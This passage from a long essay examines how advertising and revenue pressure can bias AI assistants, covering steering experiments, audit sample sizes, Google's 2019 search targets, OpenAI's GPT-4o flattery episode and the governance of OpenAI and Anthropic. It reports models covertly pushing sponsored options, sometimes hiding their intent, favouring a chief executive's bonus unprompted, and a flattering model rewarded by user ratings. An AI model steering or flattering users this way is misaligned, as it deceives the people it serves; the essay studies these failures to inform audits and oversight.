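Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do for themselves. The best remedy was to ask the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This cut the sponsored rate from 46.9% to 1.0% in the open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight probably caused much of the drop, though the paper's title credits the table. Without the table, that instruction still cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser left that rate at 20%.

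The remedy takes little effort and is worth teaching. It works when the user can state a simple criterion and the assistant can see all the options. It would not help someone who wants the most reliable car seat, or someone whose assistant searched only the sponsors' stock. It also does little for a person in financial trouble who asks an open question and is given the name of a payday lender.

### Putting a number on commission steering

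*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes a test meant to give a travel company's compliance officer a single figure for how far commission changes customers' decisions. The test shows the same simulated traveller two messages about the same holiday package. A language model told to maximise commission writes one, and the other is a bare template with the price, the commission rate and any extras. A second language model plays the traveller and rates how each message affects perceived fit, trust, risk and urgency. A fixed formula then turns those ratings into a decision to accept or reject.

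In 143 pairs, 12 travellers accepted the package only after the sales message and one accepted only after the plain facts. The net difference of 11 is 7.69% of the pairs. By McNemar's test, which uses only the 13 pairs in which the choices differed, a split at least this lopsided would arise about three times in a thousand if the messages had equal effects. With a different model as the traveller, the split was 5 to 0, or 3.5 percentage points, which was too few cases to be statistically significant. A larger run of 270 pairs gave a significant split of 8 to 0, or about 3 points.

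Pairing helps by removing differences between travellers and packages. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of commission, because almost any sales message might beat a bare list of facts. A better control would be a message from the same model with instructions to serve the traveller. Liu's simulator can produce such messages, but the paired test did not use them. The model that wrote the sales messages also failed one of Liu's quality checks, refusing or hedging in 56% of its messages when the limit was 20%.

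The package was the same in both messages, so the test measured whether travellers accepted it, not what the agent recommended. Liu also selected travellers who were already close to accepting. For both reasons, Liu goes too far in suggesting that a compliance report could describe the result as 7.7 extra steered recommendations per 100 sessions. Liu does warn that the result is not direct evidence about real customers of a site such as Booking.com.

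### Whether people notice

Formal tests matter more because users often fail to recognise paid influence. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published as *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues built a chatbot that wove product placements into its answers. Their 179 participants used it for writing, planning and work tasks. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a "Sponsored" link. About half of those shown the link still noticed no ads. Between 67% and 88% of those who got ads noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, participants rated answers containing unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than ad-free ones. When the researchers revealed the ads, many participants called the practice manipulative.

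*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular readers of e-books picked a book to keep. The researchers had made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored". With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%, and labelling the sponsored books made little difference. Because sponsorship was random, the books' quality cannot explain the gap.

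Only 22% of the people the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 15% reported bias, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. Chatbot users also rated their experience more highly than search users did, so satisfaction scores would not have revealed the steering.

Software is better than people at spotting ads inside an assistant's answers. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors to find the exact words of an ad in an answer. The larger detectors mostly kept working when the advertising style changed, but those small enough for a phone or laptop did not. All the ads were synthetic, because no public collection of real generated ads existed. Such a detector can find promotional phrases, but it may find nothing in an answer that names the sponsor's product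 in neutral words and omits a better one.

### From obedient models to deployed assistants

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the model to favour a sponsor, or at least told it that the site had one. The results show how a model responds to such instructions, not that OpenAI, Google or any other company gives them to its assistant.

Without an instruction, sponsorship can even count against a product. In the shopping tests that Columbia Business School describes, a "Sponsored" tag made the agents less likely to choose a product. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which this penalty shrank once the agent was told in its hidden instructions that it worked for a booking platform.

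A model may also favour someone's interests without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models in 5,757 trials, asking whether a fictional company should cut an investment. In some versions, the cut would lift profits enough to earn the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The instructions called for objectivity and did not mention helping the chief executive. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1% of the budget, and models that reported to an outside auditor raised theirs by 4.3%. The difference of about 4 points is only weakly significant, and three of the eight models showed no significant bonus effect even when they reported to the chief executive. Still, the result suggests that removing every instruction to favour a sponsor may not remove all of the bias if the model knows who stands to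 gain.

Tests of deployed systems are much rarer. As of November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot, an outside study of the ads that appear below ChatGPT's answers. Their own work examined the tools that AI agents call for information through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Of 101,363 public tool servers that responded, 226 returned ads in their results. The team repeated each query five times on 171 tools and also varied its topic or purpose. Repeated queries returned almost the same ads, with an overlap of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a change such as adding an intention to buy cut the overlap by 0.40. Repeating queries is a good precaution because it shows how much results vary when nothing has changed. But the team measured only what the tools returned, not whether an assistant passed the ads on or let them shape its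 advice.

The experiments also do not cover the latest models from the big American companies. The newest they include, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025. Later models will not necessarily behave better. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### How many answers a test needs

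A hundred trials were enough to reveal the very large effects in the flight experiment. Influence in a commercial product might be far smaller, and small shifts take many more answers to detect. If p<sub>1</sub> is the rate at which the assistant recommends a product without the sponsor and p<sub>2</sub> the rate with it, the number of answers needed in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

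The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when payment has no effect. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting a shift of the stated size if it exists, at 80%. For a shift from 50% to 55%, the bracket is 0.4975 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each arm needs about 1,560 answers. For a shift from 50% to 51%, each arm needs about 39,200. With 100 answers per arm, the test would reliably detect only shifts of about 19 points or more.

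A one-point shift is worth finding because it would change 10,000 recommendations a day if an assistant made a million in some category. The company could measure it easily by randomly assigning live conversations to the two arms. An outsider would need nearly 80,000 answers for one product category, and probably more, because a thousand answers to the same question provide less information about the assistant than single answers to a thousand questions. An auditor who tests 20 brands separately at the 5% level should also expect one false alarm on average, even if payment has no effect on any of them.

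No finite number of answers can prove that payment causes no shift at all. An auditor can only say that any shift is probably smaller than some figure, so the company and the auditor should agree in advance on the smallest shift that would count as a breach. Otherwise the company could commission a test of only 100 answers, find no significant difference and announce that ads have no influence.

### When the bias is already in the model

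Even a very large test can miss a bias that entered during training. Write θ for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its answers. A test that adds and removes a sponsor in the hidden instructions measures

$$P(x \mid \text{sponsor}, \theta) - P(x \mid \text{no sponsor}, \theta)$$

Both terms contain the same θ. Suppose training on sales data has raised an assistant's recommendations of one headphone brand from 45% to 60%. The brand will get 60% in both arms, and the test will report no influence. To find the 15 points, the auditor needs

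$$P(x \mid \theta) - P(x \mid \theta_0)$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> belongs to a comparison model that had the same training without the commercial signal. Outsiders do not have that model, and the substitutes are poor. A rival's assistant learned from different text and different raters, so it may prefer another brand for innocent reasons. ChatGPT's ad-free subscriptions are no better as a control. If they run the same model as the free tier, they share its bias, and if they run a different one, the comparison mixes advertising with every other difference between the two.

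An outsider could track a brand's recommendation rate before and after it starts to advertise, and compare the change with that of similar brands that do not. A sudden rise would justify an investigation, but it would not prove that payment caused the change, because a brand that launches an advertising campaign often gets more reviews and press coverage too, and the assistant may draw on those. The AI company can run a much stronger test. It can keep a copy of the model from just before any training step that used commercial data, repeat the step without that data, and put the same requests to the models trained with and without it.

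## Keeping revenue targets away from the people who shape answers

The people best placed to run that test work for the company whose income is in question. If their targets depend on that income, they have a reason to delay the test. A company can reduce this problem by separating the staff who bring in revenue from the staff who shape answers. That involves deciding who reports to whom, who sees which data, which measurements can block or force a launch, what bonuses depend on, and who holds a veto. A company can get one of these right and leave the others unresolved, as Google did in its search business.

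### Google's search targets in 2019

Google keeps revenue figures away from the engineers who rank its unpaid search results. Ryan Moulton, who has worked on ranking there for more than 18 years, wrote in May 2025 that he never learned how the experiments he set up affected ad revenue, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Jerry Dischler, who managed Google's ads business in 2019, testified that the ranking team takes no data from the ads team. Both men were defending Google, but Moulton was describing his own work, and his account is good evidence that a company can maintain this kind of separation.

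Google's search managers came under pressure through their targets. Three of them, Ben Gomes, Nick Fox and Shashi Thakur, discussed this pressure in a February 2019 email thread, *Re: Getting ridiculous*, which became public in 2023 as an exhibit in the antitrust case United States v. Google. At a finance meeting on 1 February, colleagues had asked the search team to raise its goal for daily desktop users in the United States and Germany. One argued that the goal should match the assumptions behind other teams' quotas. Thakur objected that he could not adjust the number of users so finely, and added, "There was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

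A second target for 2019 was a 2% increase in commercial queries, meaning searches by people who may want to buy something. Thakur explained the difficulty by comparing search to a shopping mall. If shoppers find what they want quickly, they look at fewer products on each visit, although they may come back more often. Better search can therefore reduce queries in the short term, so a team could miss a query target by improving search. The 2% figure was removed from the company-wide goals on 4 February, but only because a colleague feared that a leak would raise investors' expectations. Thakur suggested keeping the full goal in the search team's agreement with ads.

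The next day Dischler and a colleague declared a "code yellow", an internal emergency, over search revenue. In a message preserved in Fisher and Dischler's *Fwd: CONFIDENTIAL: search revenue code yellow*, they asked the search team and the Chrome browser team to investigate why queries were growing more slowly than forecast. They also asked recipients not to spread the news, explaining, "We also pride ourselves in not asking our teams to worry about revenue". Managers would therefore help to close the revenue gap without ordinary engineers having to think about it.

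Gomes, then head of search, wrote on 6 February that his team was "getting too close to the money". He would help find out why queries had fallen, but not help recover lost revenue. The emergency lasted seven weeks, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Afterwards Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, told Gomes that the year's plan was heading for "a bad miss" and would need "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes drafted a reply, dated 23 March in the US Department of Justice's list of trial exhibits (2023), pointing out that Google could easily raise queries at users' expense, for instance by turning off spelling correction. He never sent the reply to Raghavan, and he testified that Google would never have done such things.

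In response to the objections, Gomes and Raghavan agreed to replace the raw query count with a measure of groups of queries. But Gomes left his post about a year later, and Raghavan came to run both search and advertising.

A dispute over Chrome that spring shows more clearly how a revenue target can influence product decisions. Chrome had changed its address bar seven months earlier, which reduced the number of searches. In the thread *Re: Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2023), Anil Sabharwal, the head of Chrome, wrote that everyone agreed undoing the change would be worse for users. He offered other changes that would increase searches. Dischler replied on 3 May that these would not be enough. He said that without more searches, the sales staff would miss their quota for a second quarter and Google would again disappoint Wall Street. He asked whether to reconsider undoing the change, but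 worried about giving the message that "we're doing this thing because the Ads team needs revenue".

The thread ends before any decision, but Sabharwal had already made a large concession. He wrote that if his team had known then what it knew now, it would probably not have launched the new address bar until other launches could make up for the lost queries. A metric tied to revenue could therefore have delayed an improvement for users without anyone changing the ranking of any search result.

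Google was under pressure from both advertisers and investors. More queries gave it more chances to sell ads, and the quarterly forecast created the urgency. The pressure did not always come from the ads department. In October 2018, writing about the company's financial plan, Carlos Kirjner acknowledged Raghavan's concern that Google was "pushing monetization too hard" (Kirjner and Raghavan, 2023). He added that the revenue team still expected about $2 billion more from ads than the plan required.

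### What the companies say about separation

Google says its ads systems do not affect unpaid results. It repeated this in 2024 after the technology writer Ed Zitron accused it of making search worse for profit, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. The company also quoted Gomes's testimony that it had no direct way to increase queries except by improving search. Zitron's *In Response To Google* answers that separate systems do not prevent ad managers from pressuring search managers. The emails support this point, but they do not establish his further claim that a ranking update in March 2019 reversed earlier quality improvements, which Google called "baseless speculation". Zitron cites an outside analysis in which 75% of the sites that gained from the update had lost ground in 2018, but that pattern could have many causes and is not evidence of motive.

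OpenAI's assurance that ads run on separate systems has the same gap, because it could be true even if the managers responsible for ChatGPT had targets for ad sales or daily use. Meta had disclosed no paid placement in its assistant's chats as of May 2026, but that likewise leaves open what targets its managers must meet.

### A flattering model that passed its tests

OpenAI's case involved pressure for usage, not advertising. On 25 April 2025, nine months before ads reached ChatGPT, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

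Part of the cause lay in the training reward. OpenAI had started using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as an additional signal, and it later said that this may have weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A simplified reward shows how that can happen:

$$R = (1-\lambda)\,R_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{thumbs}}$$

Here λ is the weight on users' ratings. For the user who wants to open a café that cannot cover its rent, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer earns the higher reward when λ is below one third. Above that, training favours flattery, even though nobody has changed the main signal.

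The checks before launch did not correct this. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which some users try the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly "off". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that they had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

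The A/B tests could hardly have settled the testers' doubts. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training that rewards their approval and in a test that measures it. Only the testers could notice the problem without relying on users' approval, and OpenAI gave their view less weight than the A/B results.

OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it does other safety risks, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company also said it would refine its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

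The pressure for growth continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to The Decoder, citing the New York Times. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at whether users return, because that shows ChatGPT is useful, according to the Khaleej Times reprint of the Times investigation. But people may also return to an assistant because it agrees with them. OpenAI had some warning of this before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint, in The Star, reports that in March Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

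### Facebook's points for interaction

In Facebook's case, managers had chosen the metric partly for users' benefit. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used leaked internal documents to show that the company also had a business reason, which was to reverse a decline in comments and other interactions. The pressure was to increase usage, and no advertiser had asked for the change.

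The new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction or a simple reshare, and 30 for a significant comment, so one long, furious comment added more to a post's score than 20 likes. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages, and one in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%.

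Staff proposed removing the extra weight given to posts that were predicted to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health content. In April 2020 an employee, Anna Stepanov, reported after a meeting with Zuckerberg that he would not extend the change to other subjects if it meant a "material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the Journal that people will exploit any such formula, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. That is a fair point about formulas in general, but here the team had found a remedy, and Facebook limited its use to protect the metric it was supposed to correct.

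### Whether users' trust is enough

Companies can reply that formal rules are unnecessary because users will leave, and revenue will fall, if the pursuit of revenue makes answers worse. Gomes made a similar point in court when he testified that the ads team also wanted users "for the long run". The GPT-4o episode gives this argument some support, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days of users complaining.

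For about three months in 2020, Google deliberately lowered its search quality and measured how much revenue it lost. The drop in quality was equivalent to losing twice the information in Wikipedia, and global search revenue fell by 0.66–0.99%, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). That would be roughly $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year on the $146 billion that Google earned from advertising in 2021. A change that worsened results that much would make up for the loss if it raised revenue from the remaining searches by about 1%.

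There are good reasons to treat this figure with caution. A Google executive, Pandu Nayak, testified that a much larger drop in quality might drive away disproportionately more users, and three months may be too short for people to change their habits. Moulton thinks the judge mistook large effects for small ones. Google also had nearly 90% of US searches, and Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google* explains that the court saw the result as a sign of monopoly power. Unhappy ChatGPT users can switch to Claude or Gemini fairly easily, so OpenAI may lose more users after a similar drop in quality.

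Competition helps only if users notice a problem. They noticed GPT-4o's flattery because it was extreme, but when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot steered people towards sponsored books, most of them reported no bias. If users prefer the worse product, as they did in OpenAI's A/B tests, competition rewards the company that flatters most. Damage to trust may also take years to reduce revenue, while Dischler needed more queries before the end of the quarter.

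### Rules for targets, pay and launches

A company that accepts the need for rules could start with these:

| Choice | Possible rule | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting lines | The heads of answers and advertising report to different executives | One executive takes over both, or the head of answers has to explain a revenue shortfall |
| Access to data | Staff who train the model do not see ad revenue, bids or advertisers' names | A stand-in for revenue, such as the number of queries, appears in their goals |
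| Launch metrics | Gains in revenue, usage or approval cannot outweigh doubts about quality | Launch memos answer a tester's concern with a usage figure |
| Pay | No bonus for these staff depends on ad revenue, usage or retention | Product goals match the assumptions behind sales quotas |
| Veto | A named person with no revenue target can stop a launch, and overruling them requires written reasons | Nobody ever uses the veto, or executives nearly always overrule it |

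Separate reporting lines force disagreements into the open because neither side can give the other an order. Google had this arrangement in 2019, when Gomes and Raghavan held equal rank under the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It gave Gomes enough standing to get the query metric replaced, but it did not stop the requests, because both men worked to the same company plan. At OpenAI, Fidji Simo was responsible for both ChatGPT and its ads, so a conflict between the two did not have to reach anyone else.

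Restricting data is the easiest of these rules to check, because access logs record who opened what. It works less well on managers, who can often estimate the figures they do not see. In the Chrome dispute Fox, on the search side, worked out the annual revenue at stake from a few percentages and called it "meaningful". The restriction also makes it harder to find out whether money has influenced the answers, because staff who see only the answers or only the ad data cannot compare the two. A small testing team with access to both could make that comparison, provided it has no revenue target and does not train the model.

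A rule that new versions must not harm users is not enough to govern launches, because a test can show neutrality only within its margin of error. Gomes described many of the ads team's changes as attempts to be "revenue positive and user neutral". If each launch lowered the quality of answers by 0.2%, too little for the test to detect, then after 20 launches quality would have fallen to 0.998<sup>20</sup>, or about 96% of its original level, though every launch had passed. To catch this, the company can keep a small, random group of users on the old version for a year and compare their answers with everyone else's.

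Pay rules remove the most direct motive, but employees who own shares have a stake in the quarterly results whatever their bonuses depend on. Dischler reminded colleagues in other departments that a further fall in the share price would hurt morale among staff in expensive cities. A company could make employees wait longer before they can sell their shares, which would give them more reason to care about trust that takes years to build or lose, though they would still have an interest in revenue.

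A veto would have given OpenAI's testers a way to act on their doubts about GPT-4o. But "slightly off" is a vague complaint, and a company that stopped every launch over complaints like that would release very little. A doubt could instead trigger a short delay and a test designed for that concern. Testers could have given the old and new versions a set of bad business plans and counted how often each version praised them. The veto should also cover decisions to withdraw an improvement, because Sabharwal could rely only on persuasion when the ads team wanted the old address bar back.

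Someone must be able to overrule a mistaken veto, and in most companies that will be the chief executive, who also answers to investors for growth. At Facebook, the staff who wanted to change the formula got their proposal to Zuckerberg, who limited it.

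## Giving a board the power to refuse investors

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive and can dismiss one who breaks a promise of answer independence. It can also turn down an advertising business altogether or limit how much revenue may come from it. But in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, so investors can replace a board that refuses them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given another body power over their directors.

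### What directors owe, and to whom

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe it and its shareholders a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests above their own. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that meets both duties. A board can therefore refuse advertisements if it believes the company will earn more in the long run by keeping users' trust.

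A board's refusal is harder to defend legally if the board says that users matter more than profit. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-ads site craigslist, challenged a defence that the site's controlling shareholders had adopted to preserve its community culture. The Delaware Court of Chancery struck down the defence because directors of a for-profit company could not justify it with a policy of deliberately not maximising shareholder value. Any shareholder who held shares at the time of an alleged wrong can sue on the company's behalf, however small the holding.

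A public benefit corporation is a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty protects a board that wants to refuse money but does little to make a board refuse it. Under Delaware's statute, directors meet the duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake, and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. A board that read a careful memo about the harm to users would therefore probably meet the duty whether it approved or rejected sponsored recommendations.

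Users cannot sue over the balance. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law reserves that right for shareholders who own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic (2026) sold stock to the public in November at $83 a share, a price at which about 24,100 shares would be enough. OpenAI is valued at $852 billion, so while it remains unlisted its shareholders need a stake worth about $17 billion, and few holders of that size would sue to make the company earn less.

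### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and later planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business. It dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, intervened. The restructuring of October 2025 left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation's main powers appear in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) and in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

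- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can remove them.
- OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or its governance guidelines, to sell the company or material assets, or to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
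- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

None of these terms mentions advertising. OpenAI Group does not need the Foundation's approval for a new ad format, a revenue target or a metric for choosing between models. Because the mission-only rule covers only safety and security, the directors can weigh shareholders' returns when deciding how ChatGPT makes money.

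The scope of "safety and security" is somewhat flexible. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, points out that the term covers all actions and decisions of the committee's members. The committee could reasonably stop a model that flatters people in a mental health crisis, especially since OpenAI now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. It would find it much harder to argue that an assistant recommending the more expensive of two flights is a safety problem.

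The power to remove directors has no such limit. If OpenAI Group let advertisers influence answers, the Foundation could replace OpenAI Group's whole board. But the two boards may have largely the same members. The Delaware terms gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who do not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, and the rest may serve on both. The California terms require annual training to remind these directors that their duty is to the mission.

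The Foundation also has money at stake. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI Group in May 2026, and other investors and employees owned 47%, which leaves 26% for the Foundation. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake is worth about $220 billion. If advertising raises the value of OpenAI's shares, the Foundation has more to spend on charity. This gives it a conflict of interest even if none of its directors gains personally.

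The structure is much harder to undo than OpenAI's advertising rules. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to OpenAI Group's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree, and a San Francisco court settles disputes about it. In Delaware, the attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". This gives the public an enforcer who owns no shares, but the enforcer's agreement with OpenAI concentrates on safety and on who controls the company.

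### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from Anthropic, holds a special share that lets it elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of the four needs a further approval. Shareholders in general elect the other three. The Trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It has held its board majority since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

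The co-founders control that general vote. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by the seven co-founders, that would carry 50.1% of the votes but no claim on profits. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no vote on general matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the filing, in which Anthropic warned that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the holding company.

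Outside investors therefore have little formal power to demand advertisements from Anthropic, but the Trust also has little power to forbid them. The Trust can elect and remove directors, and it receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company, but it does not approve products or sources of revenue. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that managers check new models for catastrophic risks, and not to intervene in "our ordinary commercial strategy". Charging hotels a commission on bookings made through Claude looks like ordinary commercial strategy, and ending the ad-free pledge probably does too.

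Others can also change the Trust's powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the Trust's lawyers, describes three routes in the original design. The trustees could agree a change with the shareholders or, until the Trust gained its majority on the board, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also make a change without the trustees, and the required supermajority would grow over time. The lawyers called this last route a failsafe that protects shareholders against the trustees.

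After the 2026 filing, insiders are best placed to use such an override. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold a separate class of shares, which lets them vote only on limited matters. This arrangement protects the Trust better from outside investors than from Anthropic's own staff, whose wealth also depends on the share price. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

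Enforcement of the Trust is also private. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company could enforce it, and so could groups of shareholders that had held a large enough stake for long enough. They named no role for users or a public official, whereas Delaware's attorney general can act for the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit.

### What happened when boards were tested

After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The nonprofit's board had tried to use its power once, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason (Fortune, 2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened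 to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

The board had undisputed legal power to dismiss its chief executive. The dismissal failed because the staff could move to a company with the money and computers to continue the work, which would have left the board in charge of very little. A fuller public explanation might have won more of them over. Although the dispute was not about advertising, a board that dismissed a chief executive for putting ads into answers would face the same threat, particularly if employees' shares were likely to fall as a result. The 2025 terms do not address this weakness. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*, the crisis also prompted the restructuring, so the company sought a structure without the nonprofit's oversight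 after the only time the nonprofit used its main power.

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company in federal court, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk v. Altman went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

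The verdict therefore did not establish that OpenAI had kept to its mission, or how far a mission restricts how a company makes money. It does show how easily enforcement by a private person can fail. Musk, who had the resources for a three-week trial, also owned a competing AI company and so had commercial reasons to want OpenAI restrained.

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, but can decline its broader recommendations. The board has no power over the formula that ranks the News Feed, so Facebook's researchers could not have appealed to it when Mark Zuckerberg limited their proposed change to the points for reshared posts.

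The narrow remit also restricted what the Oversight Board could find out. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The unanswered questions included how the News Feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's votes, according to the trading platform Webull, so other shareholders could not have forced him to protect the interaction metric. Founders who are free from outside investors can refuse revenue, but they may want growth as much as any investor does. The same caution applies to the founders' 50.1% at Anthropic.

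### The case for listening to investors

A board that can ignore its investors may also be free to make expensive mistakes. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, gives the example of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice-cream brand in 2000 but left it an independent board with a social mission. In 2021 the brand announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states responded by selling pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Fried told Fortune that the independent directors "could do whatever they wanted" to Unilever and were hard to remove. Fortune found the same problem in OpenAI's structure before 2025. Shareholders who can remove directors are a check on incompetence and self-dealing, which harm users too.

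This is a good argument against making directors impossible to remove, but a weaker one for giving shareholders the power to remove them, because a public official, a court or a second independent body could have that power for defined failures. Investors also don't always lose when founders keep control. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Over their first three years, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The difference may arise because strong companies are better able to insist on such terms, and the figures don't measure how the companies treated their users.

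A second argument is that revenue pays for things the public wants. Anthropic says its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that commercial success helps pay for them. OpenAI says advertising supports wide access to ChatGPT. A board that rejected every source of revenue with some conflict of interest might leave poorer users with a worse assistant, or none. Both arguments support earning money, but they don't justify letting payment change the assistant's answers. A board could accept labelled ads beside the answer and still refuse commissions that affect recommendations. It would be harder to decide on a change that earns a great deal but makes answers slightly worse, and a board can do so sensibly only if someone has measured both effects.

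### Judging whether a board's power is real

An overseer can examine four things, and should ask for documents or past decisions on each.

1. Appointment: who chooses the directors, and who chooses the people who choose them? The trail should not lead back to the chief executive or to investors. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who now choose their own successors but must consult the company's directors and chief executive. At OpenAI Group most directors must be independent of management, but the board itself decides who counts as independent.

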